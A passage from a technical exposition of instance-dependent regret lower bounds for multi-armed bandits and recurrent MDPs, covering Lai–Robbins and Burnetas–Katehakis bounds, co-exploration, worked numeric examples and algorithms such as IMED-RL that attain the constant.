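$$\mathbb{E}_M[N_T(a)]\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a\|\nu_a')\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_M[N_T(a)]}{T}\Big)\log\frac{T}{\mathbb{E}_{M'}[T-N_T(a)]}-\log2.$$

Regret controls both expectations on the right. In the rival, each step on another arm loses at least $\mu_a'-\mu^*$, so the expected number of such steps is at most $\mathrm{Reg}(T;M')/(\mu_a'-\mu^*)$. For a consistent learner, this grows more slowly than $T^\eta$ for every $\eta>0$, so the logarithm is at least $(1-\eta)\log T$ once $T$ is large. In the true model, the share of steps on $a$ tends to 0 for the same reason. Dividing by $\log T$ and letting $\eta$ shrink gives

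$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}_M[N_T(a)]}{\log T}\ \ge\ \frac1{\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a\|\nu_a')}.$$

This holds for every rival of this form, so the strongest version uses the one that is hardest to tell apart from the truth. Let $\mathcal K_a$ be the infimum of $\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a\|\nu_a')$ over all distributions in the class with mean above $\mu^*$. Each worse arm has its own rivals, so the requirements add up, and weighting each arm by its gap $\Delta_a=\mu^*-\mu_a$ gives

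$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T;M)}{\log T}\ \ge\ \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\Delta_a}{\mathcal K_a}.$$

Lai and Robbins proved this in 1985 for reward distributions with one unknown parameter, and Burnetas and Katehakis later extended it to more general families.

Take two arms that pay 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.4 and otherwise pay nothing. The rivals give the worse arm a success probability above 0.5:

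| Success probability of the worse arm in the rival | Evidence per play | Plays needed per unit of $\log T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0811 | 12.3 |
| 0.55 | 0.0452 | 22.1 |
| 0.51 | 0.0243 | 41.1 |
| Just above 0.50 | 0.0201 | 49.7 |

The last row gives the bound, since $\mathcal K_a=\mathrm{kl}(0.4,0.5)=0.0201$. Each play of the worse arm loses 0.1, so the regret constant is 4.97.

At $T=10{,}000$, where $\log T$ is 9.2, this suggests about 457 plays and a regret of 46. However, the theorem applies only in the limit, and the inequality behind it guarantees much less at this horizon. Suppose the learner's regret is at most 50 in the rival where the worse arm succeeds with probability 0.54. There, each play of the other arm loses 0.04, so the learner plays it at most 1,250 times on average, which gives $q\ge0.875$. The evidence per play is 0.0394, so the inequality requires only about 52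 plays, or a regret of about 5.

Garivier and colleagues saw the same discrepancy in simulations of Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data. On six arms with success probabilities between 0.005 and 0.05, the regret at first grew almost linearly and stayed below the asymptotic line unless $T$ was extremely large. They also prove that a finite-horizon bound is smaller than $\log T/\mathcal K_a$ by at most the order of $\log\log T$. This result holds for well-behaved classes and learners that never play a worse arm more than a constant times $\log T/\Delta_a^2$ times.

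The bound also holds in typical runs. Burnetas and Katehakis showed that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, a consistent learner plays a worse arm at least $(1-\varepsilon)\log T/\mathcal K_a$ times with probability tending to 1. A learner therefore cannot meet the requirement by playing the arm very often in a few runs and hardly at all in the others.

### The rival must allow every outcome that the true model allows

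If the true model can produce an outcome that is impossible in the rival, the KL divergence is infinite, and the inequality gives no lower limit on the number of visits. *An Asymptotically Optimal Policy for Uniform Bandits of Unknown Support* (Cowan and Katehakis, 2015) studies arms whose rewards are uniform on an unknown interval. For an arm uniform on $[a,b]$ and a rival uniform on $[a',b']$, the divergence is $\log\frac{b'-a'}{b-a}$ if the rival's interval contains the true one, and infinite otherwise.

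Suppose one arm's rewards are uniform on $[0,1]$, with mean 0.5, and another arm has mean 0.6. In an alternative model where the first arm's rewards are uniform on $[0,1.2]$, its mean is also 0.6, and any slightly wider interval makes it the better arm. Each play of the first arm gives only $\log1.2=0.182$ of evidence against this model. In another alternative, the first arm's rewards are uniform on $[0.2,1.2]$, so its mean is 0.7, but a single reward below 0.2 rules this model out. If this were the only alternative, the learner could play the first arm until it sees such a reward, which takes five plays on average, and then drop the arm for good. Under the alternative, it would never see such a reward and would correctly keep playing the arm, so its regret would be bounded in both models.

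The condition applies in only one direction, so a rival model may allow outcomes that never occur in the true model. Suppose an action always leaves the state unchanged in the true model, but in a rival it leads to a new and very rewarding state with probability 0.01. Each try gives evidence of $-\log 0.99 \approx 0.01$ against this rival, so a consistent learner must try the action about 100 times per unit of $\log T$ unless it can gather the evidence elsewhere. If the class contains only models with deterministic transitions, it excludes this rival, and a single try shows where the action leads.

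With enough prior knowledge, regret need not grow with $\log T$. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) gives an algorithm whose regret stays bounded for all $T$ if it knows the highest mean and a positive lower bound on the smallest gap. With arms of 0.5 and 0.4 and a known best mean of 0.5, no model in the class raises the worse arm above 0.5, so $\mathcal K_a$ is infinite and the lower bound is zero. The paper also proves that knowing only the gap is not enough to keep regret bounded. If the learner knows only that the gap is at least 0.1, a model in which the worse arm has mean 0.6 remains possible, and the required number of plays of that arm falls from 49.7 to 12.3 per unit of $\log T$.

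### The same argument with several states

In an MDP, the optimal policies of the true model $M$ and its rival $M'$ may share most of their state-action pairs, so the share of steps on one action no longer distinguishes the two models. Boone and Maillard instead use $N_c$, the total number of steps on pairs that have a positive gap in $M$ and that some optimal policy of $M'$ keeps returning to. The proof assumes that every outcome possible in $M$ is also possible in $M'$, and that no policy is gain-optimal in both models.

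**Choosing the event.** Every optimal policy of the rival must use these pairs for at least some fixed share $\varepsilon$ of its steps. Otherwise, one such policy could settle in a set of states where it used none of these pairs, and every pair it did use there would have zero gap in the true model. The process could not leave this set in the true model either, because the rival allows every transition that the true model allows. A policy that travels to the set and stays there would then be gain-optimal in both models, which the assumption rules out. So we set $Z=1$ if $N_c>\varepsilon T/4$ and $Z=0$ otherwise. In the Low/High example, $N_c$ is the number of times the learner tries $b$, and the optimal policy of the rival with 0.6 takes $b$ on 45% of its steps.

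**Bounding it in the rival.** A learner there can fall short of the share $\varepsilon$ only through mistakes or luck. Let $B_T$ be the number of its steps on pairs with a positive gap in $M'$. Boone and Maillard prove that there is a constant $D_c$ such that, for every learner and every $u\ge0$,

$$\Pr_{M'}\big(N_c+D_cB_T\le\varepsilon T-u\big)\ \le\ \exp\Big(-\frac{2u^2}{T D_c^2}\Big).$$

With $u=\varepsilon T/4$, the right side is exponentially small in $T$. Apart from this, $N_c\le\varepsilon T/4$ requires at least $\varepsilon T/(2D_c)$ mistakes. By the regret identity, the expected number of mistakes is at most a constant times the regret plus the span, so by Markov's inequality

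$$1-q\ \le\ C\,\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T;M')+\mathrm{sp}(b^*_{M'})}{T}+e^{-cT}$$

for constants $C,c>0$ that depend on the two models.

In the true model $M$, every step counted in $N_c$ has a positive gap, so $\mathbb{E}_M[N_c]$ is also at most a constant times the regret plus a constant. If the regret grows more slowly than $T$, the probability $p$ that $N_c$ exceeds $\varepsilon T/4$ tends to 0.

**Combining the bounds.** With these values of $p$ and $q$, the inequality becomes

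$$\sum_{s,a}\mathbb{E}_M[N_T(s,a)]\,\mathrm{KL}_{s,a}(M\,\|\,M')\ \ge\ (1-p)\log\frac{T}{\max\{\mathrm{Reg}(T;M'),1\}}-C'$$

for large $T$ and another constant $C'$. For a consistent learner, the right side is $\log T$ up to terms that grow more slowly.

Boone and Maillard use $U=1/(1+N_c)$ in place of the event. Both choices give the same result under consistency, but they differ if the learner's regret can be as large as $T^a$ in both models. The event then gives $(1-a)\log T$, whereas the same steps with $U$ prove only $(1-2a)\log T$, because the bound with $U$ also has the logarithm of $\mathbb{E}_M[N_c]$ subtracted from it.

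In a bandit, a rival model that changes one arm sets a minimum number of plays for that arm alone. A rival MDP may differ from the true model at many state-action pairs, so the theorem only sets a minimum for their combined evidence, and the learner can choose which of those pairs to try. In the Low/High model, if a rival changes only $b$, all the evidence must come from $b$, which needs the same 49.7 tries per unit of $\log T$ as the arm with mean 0.4.

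### What a learner pays if it is less than consistent

The regret in the true model affects the inequality only through $p$, which tends to 0 for any no-regret learner. The evidence it needs therefore depends on the regret it is willing to accept in the rival:

| Regret in the rival | Evidence required in the true model |
|---|---|
| Slower than every power of $T$ | $\log T$ |
| Of order $T^a$, with $0<a<1$ | $(1-a)\log T$ |
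| Of order $T/(\log T)^c$ | $c\log\log T$ |
| Slower than $T$, with no further guarantee | Grows without limit, at no fixed rate |

Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011), in *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies*, prove the $(1-a)\log T$ bound for bandits and test how tight it is on a family of algorithms. At step $t$, each algorithm plays the arm with the highest value of

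$$\text{average reward so far}+\sqrt{\frac{\rho\log t}{\text{number of plays so far}}}.$$

A smaller $\rho$ means less exploration. For $\rho<1/2$, the regret in the hardest environments grows roughly like $T^{1-2\rho}$, so $a=1-2\rho$.

Suppose one arm always pays 0.5 and another always pays 0, and the learner knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the second arm had a mean above 0.5, it would pay 0 less than half the time, so each observed 0 gives evidence of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ against that possibility. The lower bound therefore requires about $1.44(1-a)\log T$ plays of this arm. Salomon and colleagues prove that the algorithm plays it at most $\rho\log T/\Delta^2+1$ times, which is $2(1-a)\log T+1$ here. Apart from the added 1, both numbers shrink in proportion to $1-a$, so the saving is real.

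They also replace $\rho\log t$ in the formula with $\log\log t$. The algorithm still has sublinear regret in every environment, and its regret is only of order $\log\log T$ when both arms have constant rewards. So a no-regret learner need not have logarithmic regret. This result is consistent with the table, because their upper bound on the algorithm's regret in other environments is almost $T/\log T$.

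If some alternative model in the class makes a suboptimal arm the best, and the KL divergence from the true model to that alternative is finite, a no-regret learner must keep playing that arm indefinitely. Its total regret therefore grows without limit.

The inequality also implies that if a learner explores so little that its evidence against some rival grows more slowly than $\log T$, its regret in that rival must grow faster than $T^{1-\eta}$ for every $\eta>0$. Salomon and colleagues prove a related result, that every bandit algorithm has some environment in which its regret does not grow more slowly than $\log T$.

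If algorithms need not be consistent, none is best in every environment. Salomon and colleagues prove that, given any consistent algorithm and the algorithm above with $\rho<0.4$, no single algorithm can match the better of the two everywhere. Among consistent learners, however, Burnetas and Katehakis found algorithms that attain the bandit constant in every environment of suitable classes.

### Optimal actions need evidence too

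A consistent learner must also keep using every optimal state-action pair, even when one of them would be enough for optimal play. Suppose two arms each have success probability 0.5. A learner that settled on one of them would have no regret in this model, but it would lose 0.001 per step forever in a model where the other arm's success probability is 0.501.

If the learner gives this second arm at least half its steps, it clearly plays the arm often enough. Otherwise $p<1/2$, and the bandit inequality requires evidence of at least about $\frac12\log T$. Each play adds only $\mathrm{kl}(0.5,0.501)\approx0.000002$, so the learner must play the arm about $250{,}000\log T$ times when $T$ is large. A rival with 0.5001 raises this by a factor of 100, and rivals still closer to 0.5 raise it without limit, so the number of plays must grow faster than $\log T$.

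Boone and Maillard call this requirement co-exploration and prove it for MDPs. Their theorem covers an optimal state-action pair if the class contains rival models that raise only that pair's mean reward and are arbitrarily hard to distinguish from the true model. If the raise is small enough, the rival's optimal policies are the true model's optimal policies that use the pair most often. A consistent learner must follow one of these policies in the rival, and it needs many visits to the pair to rule the rival out. The condition holds, for example, in the class of all models with rewards in $[0,1]$ if every mean reward in the true model is below 1. It fails in a two-armed bandit where both arms always give a reward of 1, because no rival can give more. The learner may then settle on either arm.

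Co-exploration adds a negligible amount to the regret. Optimal pairs have zero gap, so a learner loses reward only when it travels between separate optimal regions, such as two loops with the same average reward. It can make these trips rare by staying longer each time. If it travels at steps $2, 2^4, 2^9, 2^{16}, \ldots$, it makes about $\sqrt{\log_2 T}$ trips by step $T$, and the regret they add is $o(\log T)$.

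These visits also narrow the set of rival models that matter. If a rival differs from the true model on an optimal pair, the learner gathers more than $\log T$ of evidence against it with negligible regret. The learner needs to take losing actions only to rule out rivals that match the true model on every optimal pair, allow every outcome the true model allows, and share no optimal policy with it. Boone and Maillard call these confusing models. A confusing model may still differ from the true model on a pair that has zero gap but is not optimal, because visiting such a pair repeatedly loses reward.

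## Computing the bound when every state keeps recurring

A consistent learner needs about $\log T$ of evidence against every confusing model. Finding the constant $K(M)$ is therefore a minimization with one constraint per confusing model, and a class usually contains infinitely many of them. If every policy keeps returning to every state, the problem reduces to computing one number for each suboptimal state-action pair, and a few lines of code can compute the constant.

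### The bound of Burnetas and Katehakis

Take a suboptimal pair $(s,a)$. Keep $g^*$ and $b^*$ as they are, and change only this pair's reward and next-state distributions until it exceeds the maximum in the optimality equation. The cheapest such change, in KL divergence, costs

$$C(s,a)=\inf_{f',\,p'}\Big\{\mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,f'\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,p'\big)\;:\;r'+\sum_{s'}p'(s')\,b^*(s')>g^*+b^*(s)\Big\},$$

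where $f'$ is a reward distribution with mean $r'$, and the class must allow both $f'$ and $p'$. Burnetas and Katehakis (1997) proved in *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Markov Decision Processes* that every consistent learner on a recurrent model satisfies

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_T(s,a)]}{\log T}\ge\frac1{C(s,a)},\qquad \liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{\log T}\ \ge\ K(M)=\sum_{(s,a):\,\Delta(s,a)>0}\frac{\Delta(s,a)}{C(s,a)}.$$

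In a bandit, $b^*$ cancels from the condition and the formula becomes the bound of Lai and Robbins. Burnetas and Katehakis assumed that the learner knows the rewards, so only $p'$ varies in their version. *Accelerating the Computation of UCB and Related Indices for Reinforcement Learning* (Cowan, Katehakis and Pirutinsky, 2019) restates that version.

When no allowed change lifts the pair above the maximum, $C(s,a)$ is infinite and the pair adds nothing to the constant. Pesquerel and Maillard (2022), in *IMED-RL*, call the other suboptimal pairs critical.

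### Why the pairs separate

The formula includes only rivals that change a single state-action pair. The proof therefore has to show that each pair has such a rival, and that rivals changing several pairs add no further requirement.

Let $\pi$ be an optimal policy of $M$. It keeps returning to every state, so every state appears in an optimal pair. Confusing models agree with $M$ on the optimal pairs, so $\pi$ has the same gain $g^*$ and bias $b^*$ in each of them as in $M$.

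**Each pair has its own rival.** Change one suboptimal pair $(s,a)$ so that it exceeds the maximum by some $\delta>0$, and leave the rest of the model alone. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that takes $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ everywhere else. Under $\pi'$, the immediate reward plus the expected $b^*$ of the next state equals $g^*+b^*$ in every state except $s$, where it is larger by $\delta$. Now average this over the stationary distribution $\mu'$ of $\pi'$ in the new model. Flow balance cancels the $b^*$ terms, which leaves

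$$g^{\pi'}=g^*+\mu'(s)\,\delta.$$

Since $\pi'$ keeps returning to $s$, the weight $\mu'(s)$ is positive and $\pi'$ earns more than $g^*$. The optimal policies of $M$ never take $a$ in $s$, so they still earn $g^*$ and are not optimal in the new model.

In the Low/High model, let $b$ move up with probability 0.6. It then exceeds the maximum by $0.6-0.5=0.1$. The policy that always plays $b$ spends $5/11$ of its time in Low, so its gain should be $0.5+0.1\times5/11=0.545$, which matches the share of time it spends in High.

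The changed model differs from $M$ only at the pair $(s,a)$, so only samples of that pair help distinguish the two models. The inequality from the previous section becomes $\mathbb{E}[N_T(s,a)]\ge(1-o(1))\log T/\mathrm{KL}_{s,a}$, and choosing the closest such model replaces $\mathrm{KL}_{s,a}$ with $C(s,a)$. Multiplying each expected count by the pair's gap and summing over pairs gives the regret bound.

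**No other confusing model requires more exploration.** A confusing model $M'$ may change any number of pairs. If no pair exceeded $g^*+b^*(s)$ under the rewards and transitions of $M'$, then $g^*$ and $b^*$ would solve the optimality equation of $M'$, with $\pi$ attaining the maximum in every state, and $\pi$ would be optimal in both models. Confusing models share no optimal policy with $M$, so at least one pair must exceed the maximum. The change at that pair alone gives evidence of at least $C(s,a)$ per try. A learner that tries every critical pair $\log T/C(s,a)$ times therefore has enough evidence against $M'$.

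This second half is the policy improvement argument from the proof of the optimality equation, in reverse. Boone and Maillard use the argument the same way. Reaching $s$ adds no regret, because optimal play keeps returning there.

The first half needs a class in which each pair can vary on its own. Balsubramani (2026) states the formula for exactly these product classes in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*. If the learner instead knows that an action has the same effect in two states, no model in the class changes one of these pairs without the other. Trying the action in either state then gives evidence about both, and the true constant can be smaller than the sum.

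### From policies to pairs

The first bound for ergodic models appeared about a decade earlier. Boone and Maillard credit it to Agrawal, Teneketzis and Anantharam (1988), who treated each policy as an arm of a bandit. Their learner plays a policy until the process returns to its starting state, so successive rounds are independent. If $\alpha(\pi)$ is the number of steps spent on policy $\pi$ per unit of $\log T$, the constant is the smallest value of $\sum_\pi\alpha(\pi)(g^*-g^\pi)$ for which those steps give enough evidence against every rival.

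On the Low/High model, the only suboptimal policy is "always $b$", which loses 0.0556 per step. It tries $b$ in 55.6% of its steps, and each try gives 0.0201 units of evidence. Collecting one unit of evidence therefore takes $1/(0.556\times0.0201)=89.4$ steps, for a total loss of $89.4\times0.0556=4.97$. Boone and Maillard note that the two forms coincide for every ergodic model.

The 1997 version is much easier to use because it counts state-action pairs instead of policies. With ten states and ten actions per state, there are ten billion policies but only a hundred pairs. An algorithm that explores policies in turn has what Boone and Maillard call "a tremendous burn-in phase". The policy version also measures regret by the time spent on whole policies, so it applies only to learners that keep a policy fixed until the process returns to the state where it started, while counting how often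 each pair is tried works for any learner.

### A weaker condition is enough

In 2025, Boone and Maillard extended the formula to every communicating model in which some gain-optimal policy keeps returning to every state, even if other policies do not. They call such models optimally recurrent.

The proof above carries over with little change. It needs $\pi$ to visit every state, which we now assume. It also needs $\pi'$ to keep returning to $s$, which it does because $\pi'$ follows $\pi$ in every other state and $\pi$ always leads back to $s$.

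Suppose Low has a third action $c$ that earns 0 and always leaves the process in Low. A policy that always plays $c$ there never leaves Low, so the model is no longer recurrent and the 1997 theorem does not apply, although optimal play still visits both states. The gap of $c$ is 0.5, and in the closest rival $c$ moves up with probability just above 0.5. Each try of $c$ that stays in Low gives $\log2=0.693$ of evidence against this rival, so $c$ adds $0.5/0.693=0.72$ to the constant.

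That figure is for a learner that does not know which transitions are possible. If the learner knows that $c$ never moves up, the class contains no such rival, $C$ is infinite, and $c$ adds nothing to the bound. Pesquerel and Maillard cover both cases, which have different lower bounds and different algorithms.

When optimal play avoids some of the states, a rival model can have a different bias in those states, and the learner loses reward on the way to them, so the closed formula no longer holds in general.

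### Solving the Low/High model

Suppose the learner knows the rewards. Only $b$ has a positive gap. It gives no reward in Low, and High is worth $h$ more than Low. In a rival model where $b$ leads to High with probability $q$, $b$ is therefore the better action when $qh>g^*$. In both versions of the model, this means that $q$ must exceed the success probability of $a$.

| | Original | Slow |
|---|---|---|
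| Value of High over Low, $h$ | 1 | 10 |
| Probability $q$ that the rival must exceed | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| $C(\text{Low},b)$ | $\mathrm{kl}(0.4,0.5)=0.0201$ | $\mathrm{kl}(0.04,0.05)=0.00113$ |
| Tries of $b$ per unit of $\log T$ | 49.7 | 888 |
| Constant $K(M)$ | 4.97 | 88.8 |
| $K(M)\log T$ at $T=1{,}000{,}000$ | 69 | 1,226 |

The original model has the same constant as the bandit with success probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, because an arrival in High is worth exactly 1 and each try of $b$ either succeeds or fails in reaching High. The slow model has the same gap but requires about 18 times as many tries, so its constant is about 18 times as large.

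The last row is an asymptotic formula evaluated at a finite $T$, and in the slow model it can be far too large at shorter horizons. At $T=10{,}000$ it gives 817, but a learner that always plays $b$ loses only about 556, and no policy in this model loses more per step. The formula exceeds this maximum whenever $T$ is below about 15,000.

Neither constant would change if the learner did not know the reward function in advance, provided that rewards lie in $[0,1]$. A rival could then give $b$ a positive mean reward $m$ in Low, where the true reward is always 0. This would add at least $m$ to the evidence against the rival from each try, because the rival has to make a reward of 0 less likely. The rival could then use a slightly lower $q$, but that would reduce the evidence by at most $0.4m$ in the original model and about $0.02m$ in the slow one. The rival that produces the least evidence therefore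 leaves the reward unchanged.

### More than two states

With more states, $p'$ has many components. Cowan and colleagues reduce the problem to one unknown when the rewards are known. Let $\rho=g^*+b^*(s)-r(s,a)$, which is the expected bias of the next state that would make the pair optimal, and write $p(s')$ for $p(s'\mid s,a)$. If $\rho$ lies below the largest value of $b^*$, then

$$C(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\big(1+\lambda(\rho-b^*(s'))\big),\qquad\text{where }\lambda\text{ solves}\quad \sum_{s'}\frac{p(s')\,(\rho-b^*(s'))}{1+\lambda(\rho-b^*(s'))}=0$$

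and $0<\lambda<1/(\max b^*-\rho)$. The left side of the equation for $\lambda$ falls steadily across this range, so bisection finds the solution. If $\rho$ is at or above the largest value of $b^*$, then $C(s,a)=\infty$. Pesquerel and Maillard use a similar formula, also with one unknown, that covers unknown rewards.

Cowan and colleagues test their algorithms on a model with three states and two actions per state. Solving its optimality equation gives $g^*=0.716$ and $b^*=(0,\ 0.515,\ 0.856)$, with the bias of state 1 set to zero. The three suboptimal pairs are:

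| Pair | Next-state probabilities | Gap | Required $\rho$ | $C$ | Gap$/C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, action 2 | 0.28, 0.68, 0.04 | 0.152 | 0.536 | 0.210 | 0.72 |
| State 2, action 1 | 0.88, 0.01, 0.11 | 0.661 | 0.761 | 1.614 | 0.41 |
| State 3, action 2 | 0.43, 0.35, 0.22 | 0.573 | 0.942 | $\infty$ | 0 |

The constant is 1.13, which gives a regret of about 10 at $T=10{,}000$. The pair in state 3 needs no exploration. Even if it led to the best state with certainty, its next state would be worth 0.856, less than the required 0.942. A learner that knows the rewards and has a good estimate of $b^*$ can therefore discard this action without learning where it leads.

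The state-action pair with the smallest gap adds the most to the constant. In the closest alternative model for that pair, the probability of reaching state 3 rises from 0.04 to 0.24.

### What the span contributes

The exact constant depends on every transition probability of the suboptimal pairs. A cruder estimate needs only the span and the gap.

Suppose again that the learner knows the rewards. To make $(s,a)$ optimal, a rival must raise the expected bias of the next state by at least $\Delta$, short for $\Delta(s,a)$. Let $d$ be the total probability that it moves from some next states to others. Moving probability $d$ raises the expected bias by at most $d\,\mathrm{sp}(b^*)$, so $d\ge\Delta/\mathrm{sp}(b^*)$. Pinsker's inequality states that the KL divergence is at least $2d^2$. Hence

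$$C(s,a)\ge\frac{2\Delta^2}{\mathrm{sp}(b^*)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\Delta}{C(s,a)}\le\frac{\mathrm{sp}(b^*)^2}{2\Delta}.$$

If the learner does not know the rewards but knows that they lie in $[0,1]$, the rival's change can be split between reward and transitions. The same argument, applied to the split with the smallest total KL divergence, replaces $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)^2$ with $1+\mathrm{sp}(b^*)^2$. When the span is zero, this gives $1/(2\Delta)$, the familiar estimate for a bandit.

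For small gaps there is a sharper approximation. Let $V$ be the variance of $b^*$ at the next state when the learner takes $a$ in $s$. Expanding the equation for $\lambda$ gives $\lambda\approx\Delta/V$, and putting this into the formula for $C$ gives

$$C(s,a)\approx\frac{\Delta^2}{2V},\qquad\frac{\Delta}{C(s,a)}\approx\frac{2V}{\Delta}.$$

A quantity that varies over a range of length $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)$ has variance at most $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)^2/4$. Substituting this maximum for the variance gives the span estimate, so the two estimates agree when the next state is equally likely to be the best or the worst one. The following table compares them on the examples so far and on the repair machine from the first section.

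| Pair | Span | Gap | $2V/\Delta$ | Exact $\Delta/C$ | $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)^2/(2\Delta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ in Low, original | 1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.97 | 5 |
| $b$ in Low, slow | 10 | 0.1 | 76.8 | 88.8 | 500 |
| Slow repair method | 5 | 0.25 | 9.5 | 15.0 | 50 |
| State 1, action 2 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 2.41 |

In the slow Low/High model, the span estimate is more than five times too high. It allows for the next state being equally likely to be High or Low, but the process stays in Low 96% of the time. The variance estimate is much more accurate there. It is too low for the repair machine, where the rival has to double a success probability from 0.05 to 0.1, which is not a small change.

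The span estimate bounds the constant from above, so we can use it to determine how much exploration is enough, but not to prove that a learner must lose that much. For the pair in state 3 of the three-state model, the estimate is 0.64, but the true contribution is zero.

Leaving out the span is also a mistake. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (Matni, Proutiere and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the requirement on each suboptimal pair as a visit rate times squared gap of at least "some absolute constant". The two Low/High models have the same gap, but the required product is 0.50 in the original and 8.9 in the slow version, so no single constant fits both.

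### Algorithms that attain the constant

An algorithm's logarithmic regret guarantee does not by itself show that the lower bound is tight, because the guarantee's coefficient of $\log T$ can be much larger. For the slow Low/High model, UCRL2's guarantee has a coefficient of about 67 million, compared with 88.8 in the lower bound.

Burnetas and Katehakis did match the constant, with a policy that computes an index for each action. Cowan and colleagues describe a slightly simplified version, which does the following at every step $t$:

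1. It estimates the transition probabilities from the counts so far.
2. It marks an action as well tried if the learner has taken it at least $(\log n)^2$ times in $n$ visits to the state. Using only these actions, it solves the optimality equation of the estimated model, which gives an estimate $\hat b$ of the bias.
3. For each action $a$ in the current state $s$, it looks for the most favourable next-state distribution $q$ whose KL divergence from the estimate $\hat p$ is at most $\log t/N_t(s,a)$. The index is $r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}q(s')\hat b(s')$.
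4. It takes the action with the highest index.

If the estimates in the Low/High model are already accurate, the index of $a$ is about 0.5. The index of $b$ reaches 0.5 only if the allowed set contains $q=0.5$, that is, if $\mathrm{kl}(0.4,0.5)\le\log t/N_t(\text{Low},b)$. So the policy stops trying $b$ after about $\log t/0.0201=49.7\log t$ tries, which matches the lower bound.

The second step protects the bias estimate $\hat b$, because an action the learner has tried only a few times can look excellent by luck and distort $\hat b$ in every state. The threshold works because the learner takes suboptimal actions only about $\log t$ times, so their counts eventually fall below it, while the counts of optimal actions stay above it.

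The proof of optimality requires a recurrent model, known rewards, and a learner that knows which transitions have positive probability. The version that Burnetas and Katehakis analyzed includes a rule that sometimes forces a particular action. Pesquerel and Maillard trace this rule to a weakness at small sample sizes, where a state may have no well-tried action. For example, if a state has two actions and each has been tried five times in ten visits, the threshold is $(\log10)^2=5.3$ and neither action passes. Cowan and colleagues handle this case by temporarily admitting every action.

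Pesquerel and Maillard's own algorithm, IMED-RL, compares each action with the most-tried action in the same state. In the example the threshold becomes $(\log5)^2=2.6$, and both actions pass. Some action always does, because $x$ is larger than $(\log x)^2$ for every $x\ge1$. The algorithm needs no forcing rule and has no parameters to tune. In the current state it takes the action with the lowest value of

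$$N_t(s,a)\,\hat C_t(s,a)+\log N_t(s,a),$$

where $\hat C_t$ is the estimate of $C$, equal to zero for the action that currently looks best. The first term is the evidence so far that $a$ is suboptimal. If this evidence is $x$, the probability that $a$ is optimal after all is roughly $e^{-x}$, and the rule keeps the share of visits spent on $a$ from falling below that probability.

They prove that the regret of IMED-RL is at most $K(M)\log T$ plus a term of order $(\log T)^{10/11}$. Dividing by $\log T$ and letting $T$ grow gives exactly the lower bound. Their conditions are that:

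- the model is ergodic, by which they mean what the first section called recurrent;
- rewards have light tails and a known upper limit, and every mean reward lies strictly below that limit.

The learner need not know the rewards or which transitions are possible.

So the constant is tight, but the convergence is slow. At a million steps, $(\log T)^{10/11}$ is 10.9 and $\log T$ is 13.8, so the theorem allows a second term nearly as large as the first. Pesquerel and Maillard state that this term becomes a constant if rewards also have a known lower limit. The regret can also lie well below $K(M)\log T$. With perfect estimates in the original Low/High model, the rule would have tried $b$ about 360 times after a million steps, for a loss of 36, while the asymptotic formula gives 686 tries and a loss of 69. The gap comes from the term $\log N_t$, which becomes negligible only when $\log T$ is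 large. Balsubramani also measured regret below the limit for asymptotically optimal bandit algorithms.

### The price of a simpler index

Step 3 of the 1997 policy requires a nonlinear optimization over all next-state distributions for every action. Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *Optimistic Linear Programming gives Logarithmic Regret for Irreducible MDPs*, replace the KL divergence with the $L_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Their algorithm uses linear programming to find the best $q$ within $\sqrt{2\log t/N_t(s,a)}$ of the estimate. Unlike the 1997 policy, it does not need to know which transitions are possible, and the proof is shorter. They still assume a recurrent model with known rewards.

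The guarantee has the same form as the lower bound, with a larger constant. If $J(s,a)$ is the smallest squared $L_1$ distance to a next-state distribution that makes the pair optimal, the regret is at most

$$\sum_{(s,a)\ \text{critical}}\frac{2\,\Delta(s,a)}{J(s,a)}\,\log T$$

up to terms that grow more slowly. Pinsker's inequality gives $C\ge J/2$, so this sum is never smaller than $K(M)$. For the Low/High model, the closest such distribution moves probability 0.1 from Low to High. The $L_1$ distance is therefore 0.2, $J$ is 0.04, and the constant is 5, so the simplification costs less than 1%. In the slow version $J$ is 0.0004 and the constant is 500, which is 5.6 times the lower bound.

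These numbers match the span estimates in the previous table. With two states the match is exact, because all the probability moves between the states with the highest and lowest bias. With more states, $2\Delta/J$ is at most $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)^2/(2\Delta)$ and can be smaller. Tewari and Bartlett give a similar estimate for their whole sum, $2SA\,H^2/\Delta_{\min}$, where $H$ is the largest absolute value of the bias and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap of a critical pair. They set the bias to zero in one state, so $H$ can be as large as the span. If we shift the bias so that its highest and lowest values are equally far from zero, $H$ is half the span and each pair again contributes $\mathrm{sp}(b^*)^2/(2\Delta_{\min})$.

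The simpler index is therefore a poor choice when the transitions that matter are rare, as in the slow model. The computational argument for it has also weakened. Cowan and colleagues show that the KL index can be found by solving two equations in two unknowns, however many states there are. In their timings, with up to 10,000 states, this was faster than solving the linear program. They used general-purpose software for the linear program, though, and a dedicated solver would have narrowed the difference.

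## Adding the cost of reaching the places that must be explored

The sum over state-action pairs relies on optimal play returning to every state. In a communicating model, optimal play may settle in one part of the state space, and a learner that has to test an action elsewhere must travel there and back, which usually adds regret.

### Where the formula for single pairs fails

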